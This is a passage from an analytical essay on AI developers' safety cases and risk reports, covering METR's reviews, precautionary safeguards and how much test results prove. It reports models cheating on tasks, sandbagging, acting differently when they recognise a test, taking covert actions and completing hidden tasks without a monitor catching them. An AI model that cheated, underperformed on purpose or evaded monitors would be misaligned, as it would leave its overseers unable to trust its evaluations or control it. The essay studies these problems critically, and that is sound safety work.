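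People who favour an overall judgement can reasonably point out that METR used their method, since it reached its own view from everything it knew. This shows that the method can work for a reviewer with private access and its own test results, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether to believe the report from the report alone.

### The review of the sabotage report

METR had reached a similarly split verdict two months earlier in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which assessed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its developer's intentions. METR agreed that this risk was very low but not negligible, and it accepted three of the four general claims behind the argument. It marked as "uncertain" the remaining claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's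 alignment assessment.

One reason was evaluation awareness, since METR expected models to recognise that many of the test scenarios were artificial. Another was that METR knew of misbehaviour the assessment had missed. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, although its methods for detecting cheating differed between the two models. METR did not regard such behaviour as a strong sign of a coherent harmful goal, but an assessment that misses minor misbehaviour may also miss something worse.

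METR also wanted stronger evidence about concealment. Anthropic had not tried to train Opus 4.6 to hide its reasoning, which would have given a better idea of how well it could do so at most. METR's preliminary results suggested that the previous model, Opus 4.5, could sometimes evade monitoring when it worked without writing out its reasoning, and METR expected Opus 4.6 to be able to do the same.

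Because Anthropic had set out its argument claim by claim, METR could work out which conclusions its doubt affected. The argument that risk was low relied on the alignment assessment for three of the eight routes to harm: subtly underperforming on safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, and sabotaging decisions inside major governments. METR only "mostly agreed" that these three contributed little risk, but agreed without qualification about the other five. If a company publishes only an overall judgement, nobody outside it can tell how much of that judgement depends on the claim in doubt.

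METR also had doubts about the premise that supports much of Anthropic's argument, that the model is bad at hiding things. METR still agreed with the overall conclusion, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

METR's review improved Anthropic's report. After seeing the first draft of the review, Anthropic revised the report, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. Anthropic also told METR privately that the experiments behind one worrying result, Opus 4.6's high score on a test of completing hidden tasks, had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in the other experiments.

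### Limits of the reviews

Both reviews depended on Anthropic's cooperation. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information or veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing from the review of automated research. In the sabotage review, METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed if one had never appeared. But a reviewer has a reason to soften its criticism when it knows that the company under review can block publication.

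METR wanted to give up the general veto, and it prepared its first Frontier Risk Report (METR, 2026) on other terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could decide which of their private evidence the report disclosed, but they had no editorial control. Outside review of a developer's own risk reports is still not routine. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not done so.

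The reviews were also narrow and, in one case, late. METR did not assess the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, and said it lacked the expertise to compare AI research with those fields. It finished its review of automated research on 27 April, after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. If a review takes longer than the gap between models, the public can learn from it that an argument was inadequate, but too late to stop anyone from acting on that argument.

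### The York critique

Feakins and colleagues would say that a better survey and a faster review would not solve the main problem. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and revise it until the system goes out of service. They identify the hazards, eliminate those they can, reduce the others and record who has accepted the remaining risk. AI researchers have mostly written safety cases to justify releasing finished models. These cases amount to saying that the developer looked for dangerous behaviour and didn't find any. Aircraft, by contrast, are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

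The York researchers also point out that people who promote AI safety cases usually appeal to the success of safety cases in other industries. That appeal fails if AI developers use the name without the methods that produced the success.

Following those methods would change the evidence a developer needs. To argue that a model is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, the developer would have to explain what it did about dangerous material in the training data, how it trained the model to refuse harmful requests, what further safeguards it added and what risk remained. The finished model's test scores would be only one part of the case, so a saturated test would weaken the case but not leave it without support.

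The critique applies most clearly to Anthropic's argument about automated research, which relied on opinions about a finished model. It applies less to the argument about misaligned models, for which Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for incentives to seek power. But the comparison with aircraft is limited for automated research, because the hazard comes from an ability that AI companies very much want their models to have. They can't remove that ability without giving up much of what they are trying to build, so most of the safety case has to be about how they control the model's use.

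Feakins and colleagues also concede that AI lacks most of the industry standards that define what a safety case must show in other fields, and that many of those fields' quantitative methods may not work for AI. They add that even a negligible chance of a model causing an existential catastrophe would make an ordinary calculation of probability and severity break down, because the harm would be so large. Their answer is the British rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company may stop reducing a risk when the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But without a regulator to enforce the rule, the decision stays with the developer whose judgement was in doubt.

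### Whether developers can meet the standard in time

Ryan Greenblatt broadly agreed with Anthropic's verdicts on Opus 4.5, but he doubts that developers can produce convincing safety cases for much more powerful systems. In early 2025 he considered AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive work. His standard for a safety case was that it show at most a 0.25 per cent chance of existential catastrophe over the lifetime of the company. He thought companies had less than a 20 per cent chance of making that case if they built such AI within four years.

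One difficulty is that the company would have to protect the model from theft by the most capable states. The other is scheming, in which a model conceals its aims and works against its developer. Greenblatt could imagine very favourable evidence lowering his estimate of the chance of scheming to about 3 per cent. Reaching 0.25 per cent would then require a further reduction by a factor of about 12, either through more evidence or through safeguards that work even against a scheming model. He considered this quite difficult, even on optimistic assumptions.

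In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Greenblatt argues that asking for safety cases puts researchers under pressure to write bad ones, because their task is to argue that a model is safe and the company probably won't stop if they fail. He would prefer developers to publish a report that collects the strongest evidence for and against risk and need not reach a verdict. He accepts that the burden of proof lies with developers, and thinks they should say so when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety.

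Safety engineers know this side effect well. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) looked back on his inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. The aircraft's safety case, which had taken four years to write, declared the Nimrod safe but failed to deal with the fuel and hot pipes that caused the fire. He found that military safety cases in general had become "self-fulfilling" exercises in arguing for safety, and he called the result "paper safety". He still considered safety cases invaluable when used properly, and recommended that the armed forces write them in-house with the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, and rename them "risk cases".

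Feakins and colleagues make essentially this reply to Greenblatt. They argue that he has described a bad safety case, and that a good one would collect evidence about risk throughout development, which is much of what he wants from a risk report. They add that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Anthropic's experience also suggests that the name makes little difference. It published its survey in a document called a Risk Report, and the survey questions still favoured the reassuring answer.

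This is a good reply to the worry about bias, but it doesn't show that developers can meet the standard within four years. Safety engineers can say that they don't need to show this. If nobody can build a safe bridge across a particular river, the inspector should not lower the standard until one passes. But a bridge doesn't open if its builders fail to make the safety case, whereas Greenblatt expects AI companies to carry on regardless. He thinks that a company more responsible than its rivals may even be right to do so, because it could use its models to reduce the risks that the others create.

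He may be right about that, but his argument is about what a company should do, not what it may claim. A company can have good reasons to continue with a model that it can't show to be safe, but those reasons don't make the model safer. In February, Anthropic could have written, and proved, that its tests no longer ruled out the threshold, that 11 of 16 staff had at first thought a replacement less likely than not, and that it believed the risk was very low for reasons it could only partly share.

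## The view that uncertainty calls for precaution instead of a verdict

A developer that published such a candid statement would still have to decide how to treat the model. On the precautionary view, a developer that can't rule out a danger should leave the factual question open and treat the model as if it had crossed the capability threshold, which is called a precautionary classification. This seems to avoid the argument about how much evidence a low-risk conclusion needs, because a developer can install a filter without proof of danger.

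### The cost of being wrong

The philosophical case for precaution starts from the fact that some mistakes are worse than others. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid taking this into account. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how sure they need to be "will depend on how serious a mistake would be". We should be very sure before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison, but we can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic explosion wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked the question.

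Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". If Rudner is right, two people could agree on the probability that a model is dangerous and still disagree about whether the evidence justifies calling it safe, because one of them thinks a mistake would be worse than the other does.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that it isn't a scientist's job to accept hypotheses. One hypothesis can matter to many decisions, and an error would do more harm in some than in others. If a laboratory tests a water supply for bacteria, for example, a hospital needs to be much surer of the result than a car wash does. The laboratory can serve both by reporting a probability and letting each customer decide what to do.

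Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the probability, so reporting it still requires a value judgement. That isn't very convincing, since someone can be 70 per cent confident of rain without accepting any hypothesis about their own confidence. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics of Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Advisers usually have to express their views in a standard form, such as a scale of verbal labels, and in borderline cases they must choose which way to err. AI developers make the same choice when they decide between "low" and "very low".

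Value judgements can also enter before anyone estimates a probability. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas discussed studies of whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer in rats. Different groups of pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of rat liver. A pathologist who classes borderline slides as cancerous will miss fewer real tumours but report more false ones. Expert ratings of AI models leave similar room for judgement. When Anthropic asked three chemistry experts how much Claude Mythos 5.1 would help someone plan an attack, two compared it to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0 out of 4.

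In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* and later work, Douglas defends a limited role for values. They may affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but they may not take the place of evidence. A developer can therefore reasonably ask for more evidence of danger before paying for an expensive safeguard than before paying for a cheap one, but it can't treat the expense as a reason to think there is no danger.

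Jeffrey's division of labour also assumes that one person estimates the probability and another decides what to do. An AI company does both, so even if it took Jeffrey's advice and published only probabilities, it would still have to decide whether to release the model.

### Believing a claim and accepting it

In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief, a disposition to feel that something is true, from acceptance, a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think. People can choose what to accept, but they can't simply choose what to believe. A defence lawyer can accept that a client is innocent during a trial while privately believing the client is guilty. Someone who follows the rule "treat every gun as loaded" accepts that a gun is loaded even if they believe it's empty.

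A precautionary classification is acceptance in Cohen's sense, which means using a claim as a premise without necessarily believing it. A company's staff may think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model could help a novice make a weapon, and still choose the model's filters on the premise that it could. But they shouldn't use that premise for every purpose. Counting every model they treat as dangerous, for example, would give the wrong number of dangerous models.

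The distinction also applies to low-risk conclusions. A company may sincerely believe that the risk is low without having enough evidence to use that belief as a premise when many lives depend on it.

### How small a probability is enough

A safeguard is worth having if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. Suppose it costs C whether or not the danger is real, and completely prevents a loss of L. Without it, the expected loss is pL, where p is the probability of the harm, so the safeguard is worth its cost if p is greater than C/L. If C is 1 and L is 10,000, any probability above 1 in 10,000 is enough. The developer could reasonably do without the safeguard only if it were at least 99.99 per cent sure that the harm wouldn't happen.

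A developer can therefore act without settling the factual question. If its experts' estimates of the probability range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, the safeguard is worth having at every estimate in that range, despite the wide disagreement. If the safeguard cost 1,000 instead of 1, it would be worth having only at probabilities above 1 in 10, so the disagreement would matter.

The C/L rule also gives "rule out" a workable meaning, because the developer only has to show that the probability of a danger is below C/L. Nobody can show that the probability is zero, so a rule that demanded this would require every safeguard anyone could think of.

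Filters against biological weapons are a precaution that costs Anthropic fairly little. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put their cost at close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of the company's models. The filters also hinder researchers whose legitimate questions they block.

### How developers have used precaution

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is the clearest example. The model did better than its predecessor at tasks involved in acquiring viruses, and several outside testers said it behaved in a fundamentally different way from any model they had tested. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed its weapons threshold but couldn't clearly rule this out, so it adopted its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards as a "precautionary, provisional action". It didn't apply these safeguards to Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker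 model in the same release, because it judged that Sonnet 4 had not improved enough to need them.

The safeguards included filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic said that acting early let it test and refine these protections before it needed them, and that it might remove or adjust them if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It also had another reason to have them ready, because it had pledged in 2023 not to release certain models until it had developed measures that could contain them (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

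Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked whether tests like Anthropic's can show that a model would help an amateur develop a biological weapon. The answer matters for a verdict on Opus 4, but Anthropic could justify the safeguards without it. Anthropic still needed a verdict ruling out that Opus 4 required the next level of safeguards, which it had not put in place.

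OpenAI took the same approach in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on its own computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its threshold for "High" capability, but it treated the system as High and turned on the corresponding safeguards.

Anthropic now routinely takes precautions against known chemical and biological weapons without first reaching a verdict on whether a model is dangerous. CB-1 is its label for the ability to significantly help novices make and use these weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic said it was difficult to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 had this ability. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. In a test of designing DNA fragments that could get past gene-synthesis companies'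 screening, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the same protections as earlier models it had "conservatively treated" as CB-1, noting that the new model was generally more capable than those models.

A classification like this is easy to mistake for a finding. The summary of the same document states that "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities", although the main text says only that this is hard to determine. The slip doesn't affect the choice of filters, but it could mislead a reader who wants to know what the model can do. Anthropic also says that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place. That saves effort, but it may leave the company knowing less about its models when it has to assess them against a higher threshold.

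Sometimes the precaution is to publish a report. Anthropic's older policy set a threshold for automating entry-level research, and once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain how it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold but published a sabotage report on it anyway, so as not to rely on that judgement alone.

### Safety margins

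The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) combines precaution with a verdict. Developers can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign its safety and security chapter must decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable, with a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and the possibility that the model will improve after the assessment or that someone will get round its safeguards. If a risk is not acceptable, the developer must reduce it before going ahead.

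This is sensible when the size of the uncertainty is roughly known. An engineer who knows that a measurement may be wrong by 10 per cent can build a beam 20 per cent stronger than the measurement requires. But the code doesn't specify how large the margin for an AI model should be, and developers have little basis for choosing a size. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, did set a figure. Its tests were supposed to give warning while a model would still need about six times as much effective computing power to reach a threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that its techniques couldn't predict margins with confidence.

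A developer can also build a safety margin into a safeguard, which doesn't require an exact measurement of the model's ability. Because Claude Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks than earlier models, Anthropic chose a wider margin for its cyber filters and accepted that they would block some harmless requests and so interrupt users' legitimate work.

### Whether the safeguard works

The C/L rule assumes a perfect safeguard. If a safeguard prevents only a fraction e of the expected loss, it is worth having when p exceeds C/(eL). In the earlier example, a filter that works half the time is still well worth its cost, because the required probability rises only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000.

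A safeguard can be worth having even if it doesn't make the model safe enough to release. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of losing 10,000, a filter costs 1, and withholding the model removes the risk but forgoes benefits worth 50.

| Choice | Cost of precaution | Expected loss from harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without a filter | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Release with a filter that prevents 90% of the loss | 1 | 100 | 101 |
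| Release with a filter that prevents 99% of the loss | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Withhold the model | 50 | 0 | 50 |

A filter that is 90 per cent effective is far better than none, but the developer should still withhold the model, whereas it should release the model if the filter is 99 per cent effective. The developer has to know how well the filter works to make that choice, so precaution still requires a safety case, though one about the safeguard instead of the model's ability. Anthropic accepted this for Opus 4. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argued separately that the new protections met the company's own standard. Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from known weapons for Mythos 5.1 is low but not negligible is likewise about a model with safeguards.

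This is still progress, because developers can test filters more directly than dangerous abilities. A company can pay people to attack its filters, but nobody can ethically let a novice try to make a biological weapon to see whether a model helps. When Anthropic reran its biology prompts on Opus 4, the new safeguards blocked every harmful response. But the prompts were simple, and Anthropic designed the filters mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get a model to give detailed help with weapons. It expected attackers to find new ones. The Next Web also reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) that the filters had not always been switched on.

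Precaution against misaligned models is harder to test. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues assumed that a capable model was trying to get round its safeguards, and looked for safeguards that would still work. They had GPT-4 try to hide flaws in computer code, and used a weaker model and a limited amount of human checking to look for them. This approach is precautionary because researchers don't need to know whether the model has harmful aims. They do need to know how well it could pursue them, because a test against a weak or half-hearted attacker will make the safeguards look better than they are. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 among its most capable models at completing hidden tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor.

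### When the next safeguard doesn't exist

Precaution is easiest when the safeguard is ready and inexpensive, but sometimes the next safeguard doesn't exist yet. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND judged that developers could not yet protect a model against the most determined efforts of the most capable states. If a model that reaches a threshold requires that level of protection, the only precaution left is to stop, which gives the developer a strong incentive to conclude that its model is below the threshold.

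Under the C/L rule, a developer may require more evidence of danger before stopping than before adding a filter, because stopping costs more. The rule can justify continuing, but not a claim that the model is below the threshold.

Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which it calls CB-2, shows how hard it is to separate precaution from a verdict. In May 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold to "better track the threat model of concern". According to The Next Web, the threshold had covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, but now covers those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August, Anthropic said that its models might give relevant attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. It could hardly have ruled out that they met the old one.

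The new definition may well describe the danger better, since the scarcity of top experts is a real obstacle to making novel weapons. But the evidence on Mythos 5.1 is mixed even under the new definition. In one exercise, five teams of biologists and specialists in using AI planned how to protect crops against an engineered disease. Two teams included experts in plant diseases, while the biologists on the other three were all general microbiologists. The graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best general team beat an expert team on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely made up for their lack of expertise in this scenario. In other tests, though, the model rarely produced new ideas, and it gave figures that turned out to be guesses and made mistakes only an expert would catch. Anthropic concluded that the model did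 not cross the threshold.

That is a reasonable judgement of what is most likely, but it isn't the test that Anthropic used for known weapons.

| | Known weapons (CB-1) | Novel weapons (CB-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Mythos 5.1 has the ability | Difficult to say with full confidence | No, "with some uncertainty" |
| Classification | Treated as having crossed | Not crossed |
| Safeguards | Filters, access controls and security against theft | Extra limits on sensitive biology research |

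Anthropic treated the model as having crossed the CB-1 threshold because it could not rule out that the model had the relevant ability. For CB-2, it asked whether the model probably had the ability. A negative answer is also easier to reach for CB-2 because the threshold requires a model to replace an expert through the whole process, so a model that lacks one important skill falls below it. Thresholds for separate steps in the process would give developers a reason to act earlier.

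Anthropic was still cautious in practice, since it gave Mythos 5.1 stronger biology safeguards than it gave weaker models. Mowshowitz expects the leading companies in general to follow this pattern, treating an obviously risky model as if it has crossed a threshold and changing the threshold when a crossing looks harmless. He thinks their recent decisions have mostly been good, but objects that a commitment is supposed to hold even after a company decides it is unnecessary.

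Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy reduces the pressure to deny that a model has crossed a threshold, but only because admitting it now requires less of Anthropic. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic commits to at least its Level 3 protections at its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do, but only recommends the "strong argument" standard to the industry.

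### The objection that precaution forbids everything

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strong precautionary principle can't guide anyone, because every option carries risks. Long drug trials protect patients from harmful medicines, but other patients die waiting for medicines that would have saved them. If a regulator must avoid every option that might cause serious harm, it can neither approve a new drug now nor delay it. Sunstein thought the principle seems useful only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

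Biology filters show that the problem is real, because the same knowledge can serve medicine and weapons. Anthropic gives the example of the blood-pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that blocks questions about toxins may therefore delay a treatment as well as an attack. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring sensitive work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

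In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied to this kind of objection by limiting when the principle applies. Drawing on John Rawls, he argued that people should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond the minimum it guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. The outcomes must also be realistic, so that the principle doesn't apply to every imaginable disaster. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle for catastrophic risks whose probabilities nobody can estimate.

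Biology filters fall within Gardiner's limits, so the objection doesn't apply to them. A pandemic caused by an engineered virus would be unacceptable, nobody has a reliable probability for it, and most users lose little if a model won't discuss dangerous viruses. Researchers who lose more can apply for access to a version of Anthropic's newest model with looser biology safeguards, which the company offers to vetted organisations.

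The limits give much less help with a decision to stop developing AI. Supporters of AI development say that it could cure diseases and save many lives, so the gains matter to them. Some also think that stopping could lead to catastrophe, as continuing could, because they expect less careful companies to take the lead if the more careful ones stop. Anyone who takes both possibilities seriously has to judge which catastrophe is more likely, and that requires the estimates the precautionary view was meant to avoid.

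## What a test result shows when the test is saturated or unreliable

Those estimates depend partly on test results. People who hold the three positions can disagree about how much the same score should change anyone's mind, and calculating likelihood ratios settles more of that disagreement than one might expect.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer initially assigns a 10 per cent probability (odds of 1:9) to its model having a dangerous ability. It sets the model tasks that require the ability, and the model looks harmless if it fails them. With a good test, a dangerous model looks harmless 5 per cent of the time and a harmless model 95 per cent of the time. A harmless-looking result then has a likelihood ratio of 5/95, or about 0.05, and lowers the probability that the model is dangerous to about 0.6 per cent.

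Now suppose that a dangerous model looks harmless half the time, perhaps because the testers don't know how to get its best performance. The likelihood ratio is 50/95, or about 0.53, and the probability falls only to about 5.5 per cent. The developer could truthfully write "the model failed our tests" in both cases, but the remaining risk is more than nine times as high in the second.

A third test has become saturated. Dangerous models pass it 99 per cent of the time and harmless models pass it 95 per cent of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 99/95, or about 1.04.

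| Test | Result | How often dangerous models get it | How often harmless models get it | Probability of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Fail | 5% | 95% | 0.6% |
| Misses half the dangerous models | Fail | 50% | 95% | 5.5% |
| Saturated | Pass | 99% | 95% | 10.4% |

When a model passes a saturated test, the developer can therefore no longer rely on the earlier rule-out, but the pass does not show that the model is dangerous. A failure would still lower the probability to about 2.2 per cent, but the developer should expect one less than 5 per cent of the time.

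The example also shows that the weight of "we found no evidence of danger" depends on the test's sensitivity. If harmless models set off a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, a negative result on a test with 80 per cent sensitivity lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 10 per cent to 2.3 per cent. With 20 per cent sensitivity, it lowers the probability only to 8.6 per cent. Every ten points of sensitivity above the false-alarm rate lower the probability by roughly one percentage point. At 5 per cent sensitivity, the probability stays at 10 per cent because dangerous and harmless models set off the test equally often.

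Developers rarely know the sensitivity of their tests, because they have no catastrophically dangerous models to try them on. The usual substitute is to plant problems and check whether the test finds them. For example, Anthropic gave its training monitor a set of realistic reward hacks and found that it caught about 90 per cent. But planted problems may be easier to find than real ones. If a developer hasn't tried even this, it is guessing at the sensitivity, and its conclusion about risk is at least as uncertain as that guess.

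### Absence of evidence

Looking for evidence for a hypothesis and not finding it counts against the hypothesis at least a little, so the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is wrong as it stands. The philosopher Elliott Sober explained why in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009). If an observation is more probable when a hypothesis is true than when it is false, then failing to make the observation is more probable when the hypothesis is false, because in each case the probabilities of making it and not making it add up to one.

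The two possible results of a test can differ enormously in how strong they are as evidence. Sober's main example is the search for fossils of forms intermediate between two species. Finding one is strong evidence that the species share an ancestor. But few animals leave fossils, and people find few of those, so failing to find one is only very weak evidence that the species have separate origins.

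A failed search for a dangerous ability can be weak evidence that a model lacks it, even when a successful search would be conclusive. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has the ability, and a team of experts has a 1 per cent chance of drawing it out if the model has it and no chance if it doesn't. If the team fails, the probability that the model has the ability falls only to about 9.9 per cent.

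Sober also discusses a fishing example from the physicist Arthur Eddington. Someone catches only fish longer than ten inches and infers that the lake has no small ones, but the holes in the net are too big to hold small fish. The catch would have been the same whether or not the lake had small fish, so it is no evidence about them. Before relying on a clean result, a developer should ask whether its test could have produced a different one.

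Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that this account doesn't fit the work of scientists who study the distant past, who often appeal to missing evidence even when they would not have expected to find any. Brewer thinks this is justified because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses, such as whether something destroyed the evidence. This is a good defence of using missing evidence to start research, but it doesn't help a developer that wants to end an investigation and publish a verdict.

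### Ceilings, weak elicitation and poor matches

A test can miss a danger for several reasons, and the remedies differ.

A test is saturated when its tasks are too easy, which is known as a ceiling effect. Such a test is extremely sensitive if a pass counts as a warning, since almost every dangerous model passes. But once the developer reasonably stops treating a pass as a warning, no score counts as one, and the test's sensitivity is effectively zero.

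Measurements also become imprecise when a model nears the top of a test's range. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, where length means the time a skilled person would need. Estimating it requires tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to a nearly saturated set of tasks. A developer could not have learned from this result whether the model could manage a task that takes a full working week.

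Weak elicitation means that testers don't get the model to do its best. METR ran five models on the same tasks with two pieces of testing software, and two of the models did significantly better with the older one (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The effect was modest, and the estimated time horizon for OpenAI's o3 moved from 94 minutes to 78. Models can also do better with more time and better information. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, models design RNA sequences to score highly on an undisclosed measure. Mythos 5.1 improved on every metric when Anthropic gave it graded reports of eight earlier attempts and 24 hours of computer time instead of two.

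Safety training can also make results misleading, because a model that refuses a dangerous request looks like one that can't fulfil it. Anthropic therefore ran much of its weapons testing on a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, which lacked the training to refuse. Even this version occasionally refused or underperformed. Anthropic also suspected that it had worse scientific judgement than the finished model, and said this modestly reduced its confidence in the results. This matters because Anthropic cited poor judgement as a reason for finding that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold for novel weapons.

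A test may also be a poor measure of the harm. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built the test in which models design DNA fragments to get past gene-synthesis companies' screening. Anthropic says it is increasingly concerned that high scores don't mean the designs would work biologically. Automatic grading can pass a design that would never yield a working virus and reject an approach that might. Anthropic therefore treated neither the model's successes nor its failures as strong evidence, and it plans to drop the test. Discounting both is good practice, since a developer could easily have used the doubts to dismiss an alarming score and still treated a low one as reassuring.

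### Deliberate underperformance and evaluation awareness

Harder tasks and better prompts don't stop a model from scoring badly on purpose. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could catch such a model. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team couldn't reliably tell which ones did. Studying the models' answers failed when an underperforming model imitated a weaker one well.

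Further training worked better. A single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the hidden performance. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately. This may not matter to a developer trying to rule out a capability, who wants to know what the model can do. If the score is still low after this kind of training, deliberate underperformance is a much less likely explanation. The study measured how well people detect planted underperformance, not how often ordinary models underperform.

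Evaluation awareness has a more direct effect on tests of behaviour. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were tests. The score is how often a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, below the human baseline of 0.92. Both people and models did better on transcripts of an AI agent carrying out a task than on ordinary chats.

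Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that recognising a test can change what a model does. They trained two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information from users, and then ran 26 kinds of test that differed from the training. The rate of covert action in o3 fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers varied this awareness experimentally, covert actions became rarer as awareness increased and more common as it decreased. They could not rule out that awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

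Suppose that one in five dangerous models in the worked example recognises the good test and looks harmless, while the rest behave as before. Sensitivity falls from 95 per cent to 76, and a harmless-looking result lowers the probability of danger to 2.7 per cent instead of 0.6. Nobody knows what fraction of dangerous models would do this among current models. METR raised the same worry about the alignment tests for Opus 4.6 but did not quantify it.

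For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that its monitoring of internal use had found no deliberate underperformance. How reassuring that is depends on how often the monitor would catch it. LinuxArena, another Anthropic test, gives a partial idea by measuring how often a model completes a hidden task without detection. Against a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22 per cent of the time without written reasoning and 13.9 per cent of the time with it. Mythos Preview had succeeded 15 per cent of the time in both settings, against the weaker monitor that Anthropic used before. Anthropic concluded that the evidence did not significantly weaken its claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. The result with reasoning is consistent with that conclusion, as is the result on SHADE-Arena, where Mythos 5.1 did no better than Mythos Preview. But without reasoning,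 Mythos 5.1 got past a better monitor more often than Mythos Preview got past a worse one, so a small loss of confidence would have fitted the evidence better than none.

### Four verdicts on Mythos 5.1

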